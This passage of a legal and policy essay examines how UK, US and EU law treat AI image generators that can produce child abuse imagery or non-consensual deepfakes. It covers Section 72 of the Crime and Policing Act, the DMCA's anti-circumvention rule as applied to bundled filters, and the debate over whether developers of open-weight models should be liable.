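*Crime and Policing Act 2026, Section 72* (2026) makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form. This should include model weights and the small adapter files that people add to them.

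A second offence covers generators of intimate images, or "nudification tools". According to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply either these tools or generators of child abuse images, but merely possessing one is a crime only for generators of child abuse images.

Both offences depend on what the tool is for. A developer who releases a general image model with a weak filter has probably not made it "for use" in creating illegal pictures, so these offences put less pressure on developers than the EU's test of adequate safeguards. They can apply more easily to private users. Someone who fine-tunes a generator at home to make such pictures has adapted it, even if they never share the result. The courts would have to decide whether leaving out a filter alone counts as adapting a generator.

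The offence for child abuse images has a defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the accused has to prove that purpose. This puts developers who want to test a model before release in an uncomfortable position. In November 2025, the government announced an amendment to let authorised developers and child-safety organisations run these tests.

Section 72 may not yet have been in force in July 2026, when the official online text still marked it as "prospective".

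### American law on digital locks

The main US law against breaking digital locks is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It forbids circumventing technical measures, such as DVD encryption, that effectively control access to copyrighted works, and it also forbids supplying tools for doing so.

A bundled filter fits this law badly because it controls which pictures appear on the screen, while the owner can already read the generator's weights. In 2004, a federal appeals court considered a similar case about a check in Lexmark printers that stopped them from working with other companies' toner cartridges. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front. It held that the check didn't control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory.

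The blocked picture may not be a copyrighted work, since American copyright requires a human author. Decrypting a model such as Apple's without permission, however, comes much closer to what section 1201 forbids.

Section 1201 has exceptions for security testing and encryption research, and the Librarian of Congress can add temporary ones every three years, including one for good-faith research into security flaws. In 2024, researchers asked for another to cover tests of generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Librarian refused on the advice of the Copyright Office, which concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, where a company can close a tester's account even if section 1201 allows the testing.

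That reasoning suits hosted models. A researcher who studies an openly downloadable filter, as Rando and colleagues did, has no account to lose and no encryption to break, so the licence is probably the greater legal risk.

American rules on intimate deepfakes focus on publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has adopted the same deadline, while Shultz and colleagues complain that EU law sets no fixed deadline. A removal deadline helps only after someone has published the image, and usually after the victim has found it.

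### Who should be liable

Few people in this debate defend undressing apps. They disagree about the developer of a general model whose safeguards someone else removes.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) wrote *Addition to the AI Act* for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch while the EU was still negotiating the ban. They supported the ban but wanted to punish only providers without adequate safeguards. They argue that if another company builds an app on a model and removes the safeguards, that company should be liable. Nobody can guarantee that a safeguard will hold, so making developers liable for every misuse could damage open-source AI.

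Holding the person who removed the filter legally responsible works well when that person runs a business that an authority can fine, but badly when someone anonymously publishes an altered model that thousands of people download. The original developer may then be the only party a court can find.

In the same proposal, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would spare systems that people can bypass only "with considerable effort". Leaving out a bundled filter takes almost no effort, so by their standard a developer with no other safeguard could be liable, despite their concern for open-source projects.

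Shultz and colleagues want to extend the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and give duties to app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars. They also favour liability for failing to prevent harm, following a British model. They base their case partly on the search of 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament, which linked 50 members, including about one in six of the women, to deepfake pornography.

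Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated pictures that were still online. Many of the other results were links to undressing tools on pages about a politician, or old search listings whose content may never have existed. The search is good evidence that these websites target women in politics, but weak evidence about open-weight models because it didn't cover the generators behind the pictures.

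There is still a reasonable argument for giving developers some liability. Before releasing a model, they can clean the training data, fine-tune the model and make sure that official examples use the filter. They also know that one person can remove a filter for everyone else. If developers have no liability, the people in the pictures are left to bear the harm.

The argument against holding developers responsible is that they can't take back an open-weight model. A company hosting a model can limit its losses by fixing the problem or closing the service, but the developer of an open model could face claims for as long as copies exist. A large company could respond by keeping its next model on a server, and a university group might release nothing rather than risk fines of up to €35 million. People who need a local model for privacy or offline work would then have fewer choices, while older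 generators with weaker safeguards would remain available.

The EU's final text requires reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones, and takes account of open-source distribution. Black Forest Labs has already released an open-weight model with most of the measures in the recitals, so these duties need not stop a well-funded company from releasing models openly. Smaller developers have more reason to worry, especially while nobody knows how much modification is "significant". *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, criticises lawmakers for rushing the bans through when the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices. A slower process might have produced a definition of "significant" modification.
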